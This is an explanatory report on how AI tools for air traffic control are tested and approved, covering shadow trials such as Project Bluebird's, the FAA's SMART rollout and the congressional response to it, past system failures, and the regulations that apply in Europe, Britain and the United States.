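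An adaptive assistant is harder to evaluate than a fixed one, because the participant's behaviour determines what the tool does. If it takes over tasks whenever the controller is struggling, the runs with the most automation will also have the highest workload, and a careless analyst could conclude that automation causes workload. Researchers can address this by recording when the assistant took over tasks for one controller, then giving a second controller the same help at the same moments, regardless of need. If the first controller does better, the adaptation itself is probably useful.

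Gauci, Koopman and colleagues (2026) tested a tool called ASTRA in *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction*. ASTRA predicts up to an hour ahead where traffic will become too complicated, and proposes changes of level, speed or route to prevent it. It is unrelated to the trainee-grading simulator of the same name. The real-time simulations involved flow managers, controllers and their supervisors, because one person acts on the advice and another benefits from it. If a flow manager moves a flight 40 minutes before a predicted problem, the controller may never learn that there was one. Such experiments are realistic but need many participants, since twelve people in teams of four make only three independent teams.

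For *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié and Kebir (2026) held workshops with expert controllers before testing performance, asking which tasks a machine may take over, how much warning it should give, and when it should explain itself. Their design limits the automation to supporting tasks and always shows who is responsible for what. Workshops are a cheap way to rule out designs that controllers would hate, but they can't show how anyone behaves at the end of a busy shift. The controllers in MAHALO also did not always prefer the advice modelled on their own solutions.

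AI4REALNET, a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic, studies three ways of dividing control between people and AI, starting from full human control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* describes the project's work up to September 2025. The project does not yet seem to have published an experiment with working controllers, so MAHALO remains the most detailed published test of AI conflict advice with experienced controllers.

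### Small samples and short sessions

Controllers are scarce, and those who volunteer for an experiment on AI may be more curious about it than their colleagues. Trainees are easier to recruit, but the Swedish follow-up gives some reason to doubt that they can replace experienced controllers in experiments. The trainees rejected 10 of 36 pieces of advice, and the experienced controllers rejected 1 of 20. With so few people, the difference may be due to chance, but it went against the natural guess that experts would reject more advice.

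The sessions are also short. MAHALO's eighteen aided runs lasted about two and a half minutes each, so the controllers spent roughly 45 minutes with a tool they might use for years if it entered service. Westin and colleagues defend the short scenarios as a compromise, since the models needed as many solved conflicts as possible and each controller was available for only three hours. Fourteen experts and controllers had found the approach acceptable at an earlier workshop. This defence is fair for a study of preferences, but not for a study of over-reliance, which probably takes longer than 45 minutes to develop.

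In MAHALO the simulator also stopped after every piece of advice to ask whether the controller agreed with it and understood it, and controllers who expect such questions are likely to read the advice more carefully than usual. The instructions at Shannon raise a similar concern, because they may have made controllers more or less willing to accept advice in general. Westin reasonably replies that they should have affected both kinds of advice equally, so the comparison between the two is still valid. The same reasoning applies to most effects of novelty and observation. It supports relying on the 18-point difference in acceptance between the controllers' own solutions and their colleagues', but not on the 75% acceptance rate as a prediction for a control room.

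Westin thinks that matching advice to each controller's own style may be most useful when a tool is new and controllers don't yet trust it. The 2015 study proposes that a tool could also act as a kind of trainer, imitating each controller at first and then gradually moving towards better solutions. All the experiments covered only the first few hours of use, so they can't show whether the benefit of matching fades or whether controllers would follow a tool that slowly changed its style. Controllers might follow such a tool too willingly and adopt its weaknesses.

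An experiment lasting a few hours can't measure how much skill controllers lose over years. Controllers in the United Kingdom must already control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified, which suggests that the profession expects skills to fade quickly without practice. Procter and Rouncefield consider skill loss a particular risk if controllers mainly supervise an agent that runs the sector. They suggest rotating people between roles, keeping some hands-on control, and training controllers in the agent's limits. To find out whether such measures work, a provider could test its controllers in a simulator without the tool, once before the tool enters service and then every six months, and compare their results with those of controllers at a centre that doesn't have it.

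## Shadow running, live trials and first use

In shadow mode, a tool works on live data from a control centre while controllers handle the real aircraft. The tool's decisions never reach a pilot, so testers can safely try even a tool that has failed its examinations. A limited live trial lets the tool influence some real flights, and a staged release gradually extends it to more flights. Each step makes the evidence more realistic, but testers lose the freedom to repeat a situation or leave a mistake uncorrected.

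### A one-way feed

Karp and Iannotta describe the shadow trial that Project Bluebird planned. Live flight data goes from the operations room at Swanwick, in southern England, to servers in the same building, then to NATS's nearby offices, and finally to a commercial cloud where the researchers work. Data can flow only outwards. "There's no way in," said Richard Cannon of NATS, the project's principal investigator. This one-way flow is a stronger safeguard than telling staff to ignore the agent's output, because a fault or an intruder in the research system has no path back to the controllers' equipment.

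Inside the digital twin, the agent controls simulated copies of the aircraft in the tested sector while human controllers direct the real ones. Afterwards, the researchers compare how the agent handled the copies with how the controllers handled the real aircraft.

A simpler design has no copies. The agent reads the real traffic picture every few seconds, and the testers record which clearance it would give. Every decision then starts from a real situation instead of a simulated one, but the agent never has to deal with the results of its own decisions. If it would climb an aircraft into a busy level and the controller doesn't, the picture it reads six seconds later shows none of the problems that the climb could have caused. A poor agent could look competent for hours because a good controller is managing the traffic. This design may be enough for a tool that gives occasional advice, but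 an agent meant to run a sector needs to be tested with the copies.

### One aircraft, two clearances

Suppose EAST1 and NORTH1, the two aircraft that cross at right angles at FL330 in the earlier examples, are real flights. After one minute, the controller turns NORTH1 20 degrees left, and it passes 11 miles from EAST1. At the same moment, the agent slows NORTH1 in its simulation, where the two aircraft pass 5.4 miles apart. Nobody can tell from the radar data whether the real pair would also have passed 5.4 miles apart if the controller had slowed NORTH1 instead. The crew might have slowed late, or EAST1 might have met an unexpected headwind, and the aircraft could have lost separation.

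The central difficulty of shadow mode is that the real flight can be used to check the simulated one only until the agent's clearance differs from the controller's. After that, only the simulator can estimate the outcome of the agent's choice, because the real aircraft didn't follow it. The two flights also diverge quickly. Five minutes after the two clearances, the copy of NORTH1 is about 14 miles from the real aircraft. The copy may soon meet traffic that the real one never came near, and the agent has to issue further clearances that have no real counterpart.

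Researchers can measure part of the simulator's error by giving the controller's clearances to another set of simulated aircraft. If these pass 10.4 miles apart instead of the actual 11, the simulator is wrong by 0.6 miles for this pair. The agent's solution exceeded the 5-mile minimum by only 0.4 miles, so an error of that size would leave it unclear whether the solution had succeeded. This check is imperfect because the simulator may predict turns better than speed changes, so its error may be different if the agent and the controller used different types of clearance.

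They could also reset the copies to the real positions every ten minutes or so. That would limit the drift but also erase slow mistakes, such as leaving an aircraft too high to reach its exit level.

Tools that only warn of conflicts have a version of the same problem. If a tool predicts that EAST1 and NORTH1 will pass 2.8 miles apart, but the controller turns one of them and they pass 11 miles apart, a careless analyst would count the warning as a false alarm. Testers can limit the analysis to pairs of aircraft that received no clearance, but the controller judged most of those pairs to be safe, so testers learn little about the situations in which a warning matters.

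Counting how often the agent and the controller agree doesn't help much either. In the MUFASA experiment, controllers rejected a quarter of their own earlier solutions, so even an excellent agent would often differ from whoever was on duty. Evaluators would learn more by showing the disagreements to several other controllers, without telling them which decision was the agent's, and asking which they would accept.

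### Why use live traffic at all?

A recording of past traffic has the same counterfactual problem as a live run, but researchers can replay it as often as they like. If the feed is one-way, the agent can't influence the controllers in either case. This raises the question of what live traffic adds.

The main benefit of running the twin on live traffic seems to be that it removes hindsight. In tests on past traffic, the twin's winds come from the ERA5 reconstruction, which is not available until days later, so a live run needs another source. If the simulated aircraft fly through the same forecast winds that the agent is given, the agent has perfect information about the simulated wind, which no controller ever has. The testers would have to add realistic errors to the forecast or estimate the wind from real aircraft nearby.

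The historical data has also been curated more thoroughly than live data can be. Keane and colleagues describe it as produced by a pipeline that gathers and curates raw operational records. In a live run, nobody can correct a mislabelled descent clearance as the controller gives it, so the twin may predict that an aircraft will enter the sector thousands of feet lower than it does.

Live traffic also prevents developers from tuning an agent to the test day, because that day hasn't happened yet. A careful team could get most of these benefits from a recording of the raw feed, sealed until the test and played at normal speed. But it is easy to let some hindsight into a replay by accident, and much harder in a live run.

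Shadow running is slow, however. It is good at finding problems with real data and timing, but even a year in one sector gives little evidence that serious failures are rare.

### Project Bluebird's trials

Bluebird's first trials on real traffic used recordings and apparently started in 2024. According to Karp and Iannotta, the project's most advanced agent at the time controlled recorded traffic in the London Middle sector, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet. Human controllers directed recorded traffic in the London Upper sector, from 30,000 to 60,000 feet, and then commented on the agent's work. Trainers from the college also took part.

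The people in the sector above could object if an aircraft arrived at the wrong level or too close to another, whereas a replayed sector gives no such feedback. The Alan Turing Institute called the results "promising", and the controllers' comments helped the developers make the twin more realistic. But the Institute gave no count of separation losses or missed levels with that description, so outsiders can't judge how well the agent performed.

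The live shadow trial was to follow in 2026. The researchers had not yet decided which agent to use and expected the equipment for the data feed to be ready by Easter 2025. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues still described the trial as an aim and said that the twin's ability to handle live one-way data was "currently being developed". That same month, Pepper and colleagues said that a live feed already let the twin reproduce current traffic with little delay. Both accounts could be true if the data was arriving but the software for a full trial was unfinished.

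No results from the trial seem to have appeared by late 2026, and it is unclear whether it took place. In its description of the project, NATS mentions using historical data to shadow air traffic scenarios but reports no live trial. NATS may have run the trial without publishing the results, or postponed it after the examinations showed how much work the agents still needed.

When Cannon referred to "the agent's live trial" in his interview with CANSO, he meant the simulator examination at NATS's college, so his remark is not evidence that the trial happened in 2025. All the traffic in the examination was simulated, and it was live only in that the agent had to work in real time while an instructor watched.

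Keane and colleagues say that Bluebird aims to perform "the world's first live shadow trial of a sector of airspace". Shadow mode is much older and is already a routine technique in the European validation methodology, so the claim makes sense only if they mean the first trial in which an AI agent controls simulated copies of all the traffic in a sector.

### ARGOS

ARGOS, Eurocontrol's prototype, may reach controllers before any of Bluebird's agents. In November, NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* cited Michael McCormick, a former airspace manager at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as saying that Eurocontrol had a system in testing. He did not name it in that report, but ARGOS is the obvious candidate.

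The report includes no test results, and "in testing" could mean anything from a laboratory simulation to shadow running in a control centre. If ARGOS has run in shadow mode, Eurocontrol could most usefully publish a sample of the cases in which ARGOS and the controllers disagreed, with other controllers' views on them, which would reveal much more than an overall rate of agreement.

### A live trial over the Atlantic

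A limited live trial avoids some of the problems of shadow mode because real aircraft carry out the advice. Britain plans one for the winters of 2026–27 and 2027–28, though its purpose is to protect the climate rather than to separate aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *The UK and Google are testing changes to flight paths* (2026) describes the trial, Operation Blue Skies, whose partners include NATS. Google's AI will forecast where condensation trails are likely to form, and controllers will ask some flights over the eastern North Atlantic to change altitude by up to 2,000 feet.

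The trial is limited to one area, on 20 to 40 days each winter, when there is less traffic, and to altitude changes within normal procedures. About 10,000 flights should pass through during the tests, and 1% to 5% of them (100 to 500) would change altitude. Google's Paul Hodgson expects that to be enough to detect a reduction in contrails across the whole area.

Each aircraft still flies only one path, so nobody can see the trail it would have left at its original altitude. But if the researchers in a live trial choose at random which of the suitable days to use the forecasts on, the average difference between days with and without them estimates the effect, without a simulator to supply the missing outcome. This works because contrails are common. The same method would fail for losses of separation, since a few hundred flights would probably contain none with or without the tool.

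### SMART: from Washington to the whole country

The FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) tool went from contract to nationwide use in about five months. In June 2026, the FAA gave Air Space Intelligence a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. The company already made a similar product, Flyways AI, for airline dispatchers. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* describes SMART as an enhancement within a larger platform that will replace the FAA's ageing system for managing traffic flow.

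SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed capacity. Pope (2026) explains in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* that specialists at a centre in Washington review the data and send SMART's recommendations to the FAA's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre forwards them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them.

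Controllers still separate the aircraft. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reported that the tool was meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, the company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, said, "This is not about automating air traffic control." Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called the tool "dumb AI", according to Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*.

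SMART needs less safety evidence than an agent that gives clearances, but safety still matters because a bad recommendation could send too many flights through one sector at once. The controllers there would probably cope, though with more work and less margin for error. Human review should catch obvious mistakes, but it is less likely to catch a plausible forecast that is wrong by 15 aircraft an hour.

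### A short first stage

SMART began limited operations on 21 September 2026 with flights at Washington's Reagan National and Dulles airports and at Baltimore/Washington International. Duffy promised a slow expansion and said travellers might not notice much by Christmas. On 10 November, the FAA announced it was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 of its en route centres. *ИИ-система за $875 млн будет помогать управлять воздушным движением* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, mentions an intermediate expansion to the centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami.

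Members of Congress had understood that the Washington stage would begin with a 90-day evaluation before nationwide deployment. Ninety days from the launch would have been 20 December, but the expansion came before then. Either the FAA ended the evaluation early, or it never intended to wait for the results, or the lawmakers had misunderstood the plan.

The FAA did publish some results. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since its launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, or 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons in total. This averages fewer than four rerouted flights a day, in an area whose three main airports handle well over a thousand flights daily.

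These savings are also counterfactual, because the rerouted flights did not fly their original routes. The 10 minutes must be the difference between the actual result and a prediction. If SMART made that prediction and tends to overestimate delays, the savings would be overstated. Traffic managers also rerouted flights before SMART existed, so some of the 180 might have got a similar route without it. The average also excludes any delays to other flights that had to wait to make room for the rerouted ones.

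A better evaluation would have been fairly easy during the Washington stage. The specialists could have withheld SMART's recommendations on randomly chosen days, and the FAA could have compared total delay across all flights on those days with total delay on the others. This would probably have taken months because weather varies so much. The FAA can still withhold recommendations at random once every centre uses the tool daily, but it will then be taking a working tool away from its users.

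The FAA could also have run SMART in shadow mode first, recording its forecasts for a season without sending them to anyone, and it may have done so. Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that officials said SMART went through phased operational testing, staff training and assessments before it expanded beyond Washington. The account includes no test results.

### Congress and the controllers' union

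On the day SMART launched, Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called for its suspension in a press release, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026). In a statement quoted by KUNR, he objected to the FAA treating his constituents as "guinea pigs" for an unproven system. Responding to critics in general, Buckendorf said much of the scepticism came from not knowing the technology and invited them to come and see it.

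Beyer then spoke to the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford. Graham (2026) reported on 2 October, in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, that the "good conversation" had eased some of Beyer's worries. A week later, Beyer helped lead a letter from more than two dozen lawmakers asking for a pause. He said in a statement, quoted in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, that the FAA had to use controllers' feedback and independently verified testing to show that SMART was safe. The conversation may have clarified what SMART was for, but Beyer still had no test results, so the two positions were reasonably consistent.

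In the letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers asked whether the FAA had completed a safety risk assessment, whether it had skipped any review steps to meet the launch date, and how SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data. They also asked whether the FAA records each accepted or rejected recommendation. That record is especially important because, if local managers reject a third of the recommendations, their reasons would probably be the best available evidence of the tool's faults. The FAA should also check whether managers are really reviewing the recommendations if they reject none.

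The lawmakers wanted answers by 19 October. The FAA did not address their questions about testing and training in its 10 November announcement, as both Ryan and Pope point out. In a separate letter on 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. They feared that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". This worry applies more to language models than to SMART, which, according to Davis, uses predictive machine learning and not generative AI. A forecasting model can still be badly wrong, but testers can score its forecasts against the actual traffic, at least where nobody acted on the forecasts.

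In WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), said that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not say how the tool would affect controllers. The lawmakers had also heard that some frontline staff learned of the launch only days in advance, or not at all.

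SMART's direct users are traffic managers, which may be why the FAA did not think it needed the union. Individual controllers may also have helped without the union's involvement. But controllers work the traffic that results from each decision, and they would probably be the first to notice if a sector kept filling up unexpectedly. The FAA could have added some monitoring with little effort by telling them about the tool and giving them a way to report such cases.

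Three days after the nationwide expansion, a communications failure stopped flights across the country. NewsChannel 5 reported that the Transportation Department, the FAA and Air Space Intelligence all said SMART was not involved. According to Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*, Duffy said a project to replace old copper wiring had flooded the network with data. His explanation is plausible, and nothing published contradicts it. But the timing shows a practical advantage of a slow release. If SMART had still been running only around Washington, a failure at distant centres would have been strong evidence that something else was to blame. Because it was in use everywhere, the public had to trust the organisations that had just installed it to rule it out.

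### ERAM at its first sites

Conventional software can also pass its tests and fail in a control centre. The FAA's En Route Automation Modernization system (ERAM) processes radar and flight data for controllers at 20 American en route centres. The FAA planned to have it running at all 20 by the end of 2010, starting with Salt Lake City and Seattle. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2012), in *Weaknesses in Program and Contract Management Contribute to ERAM Delays*, reported that extensive software problems at the first sites had delayed completion to 2014 and added about $330 million to the cost of the $2.1 billion programme. The FAA finished in 2015.

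At the first sites, ERAM sometimes attached flight data to the wrong aircraft, and it had trouble handing aircraft from one controller to another. A wrong label is particularly dangerous because the display looks normal. A controller who mistakes one flight for another may clear the wrong aircraft to descend.

The FAA had already tested ERAM with realistic equipment and traffic at its technical centre in New Jersey, but those tests could not fully reproduce a working centre's airspace, local procedures and connections to neighbouring facilities. A handover between facilities, for instance, depends on the equipment at both and on the habits of the people who use it. The first sites therefore became, in effect, part of the testing. The old system was still in place, so controllers could go back to it.

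Involving users late probably made the problems worse. In a 2012 review of the FAA's modernisation programmes, the GAO found that not involving controllers and other users enough was one cause of delays and extra costs, and ERAM was one of its examples. The FAA later involved controllers. NATCA's absence from SMART is more surprising given this history, although SMART is much less critical to controllers.

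Some faults appeared even later. On 30 April 2014, ERAM failed at the Los Angeles centre because of a single flight plan for a U-2 spy plane, which flies at around 60,000 feet. By the FAA's account, the software treated it as a low-altitude flight and began calculating how to keep it clear of all the traffic below. The calculation used so much memory that it interrupted the system's other work. The FAA changed the system to require a specific altitude for each flight plan and added memory. Years of ordinary traffic had not revealed the fault because U-2 flights are rare.

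### The British flight-plan failure of August 2023

A single unusual flight plan also caused one of the worst disruptions in the history of British air traffic control. *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the Civil Aviation Authority, examined the disruption, which happened on 28 August 2023, a public holiday. That morning, NATS's automated system for receiving flight plans received one for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

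NATS needed only the part of the route over the UK. The software had the route the airline had filed and a longer version to which Eurocontrol's central system had added intermediate waypoints. The software found the entry point to UK airspace in the filed version, but not the exit point, which airlines don't have to include. It therefore searched the longer version, starting from the exit point, for the next waypoint that was also in the filed version.

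The software found a match for DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. But in the filed version, DVL meant Devils Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass hours before reaching the UK. The exit now came before the entry, so the software could not extract a UK section and stopped. The backup computer ran the same software, received the same flight plan and stopped too, all within about 20 seconds.

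The system kept bad data away from controllers, as its designers had intended. Radar and radio still worked, and NATS had about four hours of stored flight plans. But staff had to enter new plans by hand, which was so slow that NATS had to restrict traffic severely. Airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. Stopping may also be the safest response for an AI agent when it can't interpret something, but testers need to know what happens to the rest of the traffic when the agent stops.

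The system had been in service since 2018 and had processed more than 15 million flight plans without this failure. That record showed, with 95% confidence, only that such failures affected fewer than one plan in 5 million. At about 3 million plans a year, the failure could still have happened as often as every 20 months.

Earlier tests evidently did not include this combination of a repeated waypoint code and a missing exit point. A test for it takes minutes to write once someone has thought of it, and it was a reasonable case to consider because people in aviation already knew that some waypoints share a code. A program that generated random routes with deliberately repeated codes would have had a good chance of finding the fault. Running more ordinary traffic would have been a very slow way to look for it.

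The review also criticised the recovery. The engineer who had to restart the system in person was at home and took about an hour and a half to reach the building, and NATS did not ask the manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure. A practice shutdown on a public holiday probably would have revealed those delays, which no test of the software could have done.

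## From test results to a safety case and approval

A regulator needs a reason to believe that test results will apply to a real sector next year, even if an agent has passed an examination, run for a million simulated hours without a failure and spent a season in shadow mode. Engineers supply that reason in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence and assumptions behind it. If the claim is that the system is safe, they usually call the argument a safety case. Safety-critical industries have used such arguments for decades, and according to Keane and colleagues, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) recommends them to show that a system meets its safety requirements.

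### The Bluebird assurance case

Project Bluebird has published the outline of an assurance case for its digital twin. The top-level goal claim is that the twin of UK en route airspace and of basic training "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". The claim needs context to define its terms. Here, the context limits it to civil traffic between FL195 and FL660 in the London centre's airspace, plus the training sectors. The intended use is to estimate the effects of a given set of clearances, so that people can train and test agents. A provider that wanted to use the twin to warn working controllers of conflicts would need a different claim, probably with tighter limits on error.

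Four strategies divide the argument for the goal into parts covering the data pipeline, the virtual airspace built from that data, the trajectory predictor, and the connection to AI agents. The strategies contain 11 top-level property claims, most of which split into narrower claims that can be checked against evidence. Keane and colleagues also record their assumptions and a justification for each, so that critics can see what to challenge. Each strategy depends on the one before it, so an error in the data weakens every later part of the argument.

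One branch runs from the goal down to a measured figure like this:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal claim | The twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses |
| Strategy 3 | Argue from the trajectory predictor |
| Property claim 8 | The predictor represents uncertainty well enough |
| Property claim 8.1.1 | It captures the relevant distributions for descending Boeing 737-800s |
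| Assumptions | Airspeed is a relevant quantity, the two chosen statistical distances are suitable measures, and no fixed threshold counts as failure |
| Evidence | Distances between generated and real descents, including 31.8 seconds for the time to the bottom of the descent |

The branch ends with a figure of 31.8 seconds. Because of the last assumption, no result could fail the test, and nobody can say whether this figure supports or undermines claim 8.1.1. Pepper and colleagues hope that such figures will one day show compliance with a regulator's thresholds, but no regulator has set any.

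The team could derive a threshold from the twin's purpose by making the simulated descents gradually worse until the agents' test results change. If losses of separation stay the same until the distance reaches 60 seconds, then 31.8 seconds is good enough for those agents.

Another branch, which covers the claim that GPT-5 generates the traffic scenario a prompt describes, does have a pass mark. Keane and colleagues require a score of 100% on their benchmarks because they consider a perfect score both necessary and possible. GPT-5 reaches 100% after a program points out its errors, and comes close without that help. This is a proper test because the model could have failed it, but the threshold is less demanding than it sounds, since they chose it partly because models can reach it. For requests that a program cannot easily check, they plan to have controllers score the results.

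Keane and colleagues call the case a work in progress, and they do not claim that the twin is assured for its intended use or that any agent is safe. The case addresses accuracy and fidelity rather than safety because the twin is a research tool. They say that operational use would need stricter thresholds and a deliberate search for ways the system fails.

The property claim that agents "can be assessed according to key performance metrics" is about the twin, though it is easy to misread as a claim about the agents' performance. Hawk's unsatisfactory safety grade supports it as well as a good grade would have, because either grade shows that the twin can be used to examine an agent. The accompanying text adds that an agent must pass those metrics, keeping aircraft separated at all times and matching experienced controllers on the other measures. That requirement belongs in a safety case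 for the agent, and nobody appears to have published one for any of Bluebird's agents.

### Where the argument can break

An assurance case describes one system in one setting, and both change. The most obvious change in setting is from one sector to another. Keane and colleagues want separate evidence for Medway, London Middle, London Upper and every other merged sector, with samples from different seasons and times of day. Some evidence should transfer reasonably well between sectors, since a 737 obeys the same physics in each, but evidence about an agent's decisions transfers less well because routes and junctions differ. An agent that has mastered two sectors separately can still face a new problem when a supervisor merges them for the night, because conflicts may then develop across the old boundary.

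A developer must therefore define the conditions that the evidence covers, which EASA calls the operational domain. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), researchers at the German Aerospace Center complain that this concept is central to EASA's approach but that developers get no further guidance on how to define it. Without a definition, two teams could disagree about whether the same evidence covers the merged sector.

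Retraining an agent can undermine the safety case even when its test results improve. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 10,000 test scenarios, and a retrained version fails only 10. If the old version handled all 10 of those scenarios, what the instructors learned about how the agent fails is out of date. The developers can repeat the automated runs overnight, but repeating the examinations takes instructors' time, and repeating an experiment with controllers can take months. Developers may therefore be tempted to rerun only the automated tests. A team can guard against this by agreeing in advance which tests each type of change requires.

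Retraining the simulator can also make earlier test results out of date. If Project Bluebird refitted its descent model to newer traffic, its agents' existing results in the London sectors would come from an old version of the simulator. The examination grades would not be affected, because the Medway exercises use a copy of the college's own aircraft model.

Small changes to an interface can have the same effect. Keane and colleagues require every message between the twin and the agent to arrive complete and with the right timestamp, and they require the round trip to fit within one radar update of about six seconds. If an engineer shortened the update to four seconds, an agent that issues at most one clearance per update could issue 15 clearances a minute instead of 10, more than any radio frequency could carry. With an advisory tool, the display is part of what the controllers tested,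 and the MAHALO experiments suggest that adding the passing distance to the display may change which advice they accept.

### Simulator and agent together

Keane and colleagues assume that they can assure the twin separately from each agent, but they doubt whether this will always work. Together, the two might behave in ways that nobody could predict from studying either alone, and artificial training data is hard to judge without considering the agents that learn from it. Pepper and colleagues also leave open whether the twin and the agents can be assured separately.

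Whether a simulator is accurate enough depends partly on the agent being tested. A half-mile error hardly matters if the agent leaves 8 miles between EAST1 and NORTH1, but it does if the agent leaves only 5.4. Optimisers make this problem worse because they tend to use up any spare margin that appears in the simulator.

An agent and its test can also share errors. Mallard, the Bluebird agent that checks every plan in the twin before acting on it, would miss any hazard that the twin leaves out. A test of Mallard in the same twin would miss it too. Testers could reduce this risk by running the agent in a simulator with a different aircraft model from the one it plans with, or by comparing its predictions with live traffic in shadow mode. This joint evidence takes more work to gather because every new agent needs its own.

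### Binding rules and AI guidance in Europe

The main binding rules for a new tool in a European control centre are in EU Regulation 2017/373, which does not mention AI. It applies whenever a provider changes its "functional system", meaning its equipment, procedures and people taken together. An air traffic provider must produce a complete, documented and valid argument that the changed system will meet its safety criteria and continue to meet them. It must also specify how it will monitor this in service. The supervising authority decides which changes to review, and the provider can't put a change under review into service until the authority approves the argument. In effect, the regulation requires a safety case, but it doesn't set a minimum number of simulated hours or controllers.

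The equipment itself must pass a separate conformity assessment, which EASA's *Information Session on NPA2025-06* (2025) covers. Under that framework, equipment that helps controllers separate aircraft needs a certificate from EASA.

EASA's 2024 machine-learning guidance is more specific about evidence but is not binding by itself. Conventional aviation software follows a V-shaped process, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and then back up through matching tests. EASA turns the V into a W by adding a loop for learning. Developers check the training data, train the model, test it on data it has not seen, and then check that the version installed in the final software behaves like the one they trained. Parts of the guidance can become compulsory for a particular applicant through special conditions, which are extra requirements attached to a single project. EASA said in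 its AI roadmap that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects this way.

In its conference paper of September 2026, EASA suggests questions for authorities to ask, including whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how it connects to the safety assessment. EASA says that placing a human in the loop is not enough. An authority should ask whether the human's expected role is realistic when things go wrong, and how the developers have handled training, alerts and overrides. After release, the provider should be able to detect declining performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour.

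In the same paper, EASA says that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but should have it if people rely on those outputs for safety without such a check. Nobody can fully verify a simulator's prediction of what would have happened after a clearance that no controller gave. So if a provider used the Bluebird twin as major evidence for an agent's safety, the twin's machine-learned predictor would probably need qualification too.

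EASA is developing a rule specific to AI and proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes this as the first of two proposals, the second of which will write the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists the regulations on air traffic management, ground equipment and controller licensing among those concerned.

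Neither step was complete in September 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that month that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. The first proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. Even if EASA adopted it unchanged, it would not provide a way to approve Bluebird's reinforcement-learning agents to run a sector alone.

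### Does the EU AI Act reach air traffic control?

The EU's AI Act applies to air traffic control only indirectly. Its list of high-risk uses includes road traffic and electricity supply but not air traffic control. However, Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law. Under this amendment, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components, including rules on air traffic management. Those requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. EASA's 2025 proposal adapts them to aviation, but it will bind air traffic providers only once it becomes part of aviation law. Article 108 does not bring in the Act's separate duty to monitor high-risk products after sale, so for air traffic control that duty has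 to come from aviation rules.

The law changed again in 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave final approval in June to a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The title of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that the package amends the basic aviation law as well as the AI Act. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* also redefines "safety component". This could matter for borderline tools, such as one that only reroutes flights to avoid delays, whereas a conflict detector is a safety component on any sensible reading.

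### Britain and the United States

Britain kept Regulation 2017/373 in national law after leaving the EU, so NATS would have to argue for the safety of an AI tool much as a European provider would. The CAA's publications on AI, including *Building Trust in AI* (2024), give general guidance on transparency, explainability and human oversight but don't set a programme of tests. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case built around Project Bluebird, says that the UK has no established regulatory pathway for using reinforcement learning to advise controllers in live airspace. That seems right, although the general duty to argue that a change is safe would apply to such a tool from the first day of a trial.

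The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles and future work but is not a regulation. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Keane and colleagues note that both EASA and the FAA consider learning during operation incompatible with current certification.

The FAA also differs from most regulators in running the air traffic service it oversees. A provider outside the agency would have to persuade a separate organisation that a change was safe. The FAA's internal safety rules require its air traffic organisation to assess the risks of significant changes, and another office in the agency supervises that work. Members of Congress asked about an assessment of this kind when they questioned the release of SMART.

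| Source of requirements | Simulation and other tests | Human factors | Monitoring after release | Binding in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2017/373 (EU and UK) | Whatever the safety argument needs | Part of the argument, since the system includes people | Provider must specify criteria | Yes |
| EASA's AI guidance and proposal | Unseen data, abnormal and edge cases, within a declared domain | Training, alerts, override, recovery | Degradation, data drift, misuse, incidents | Only through special conditions |
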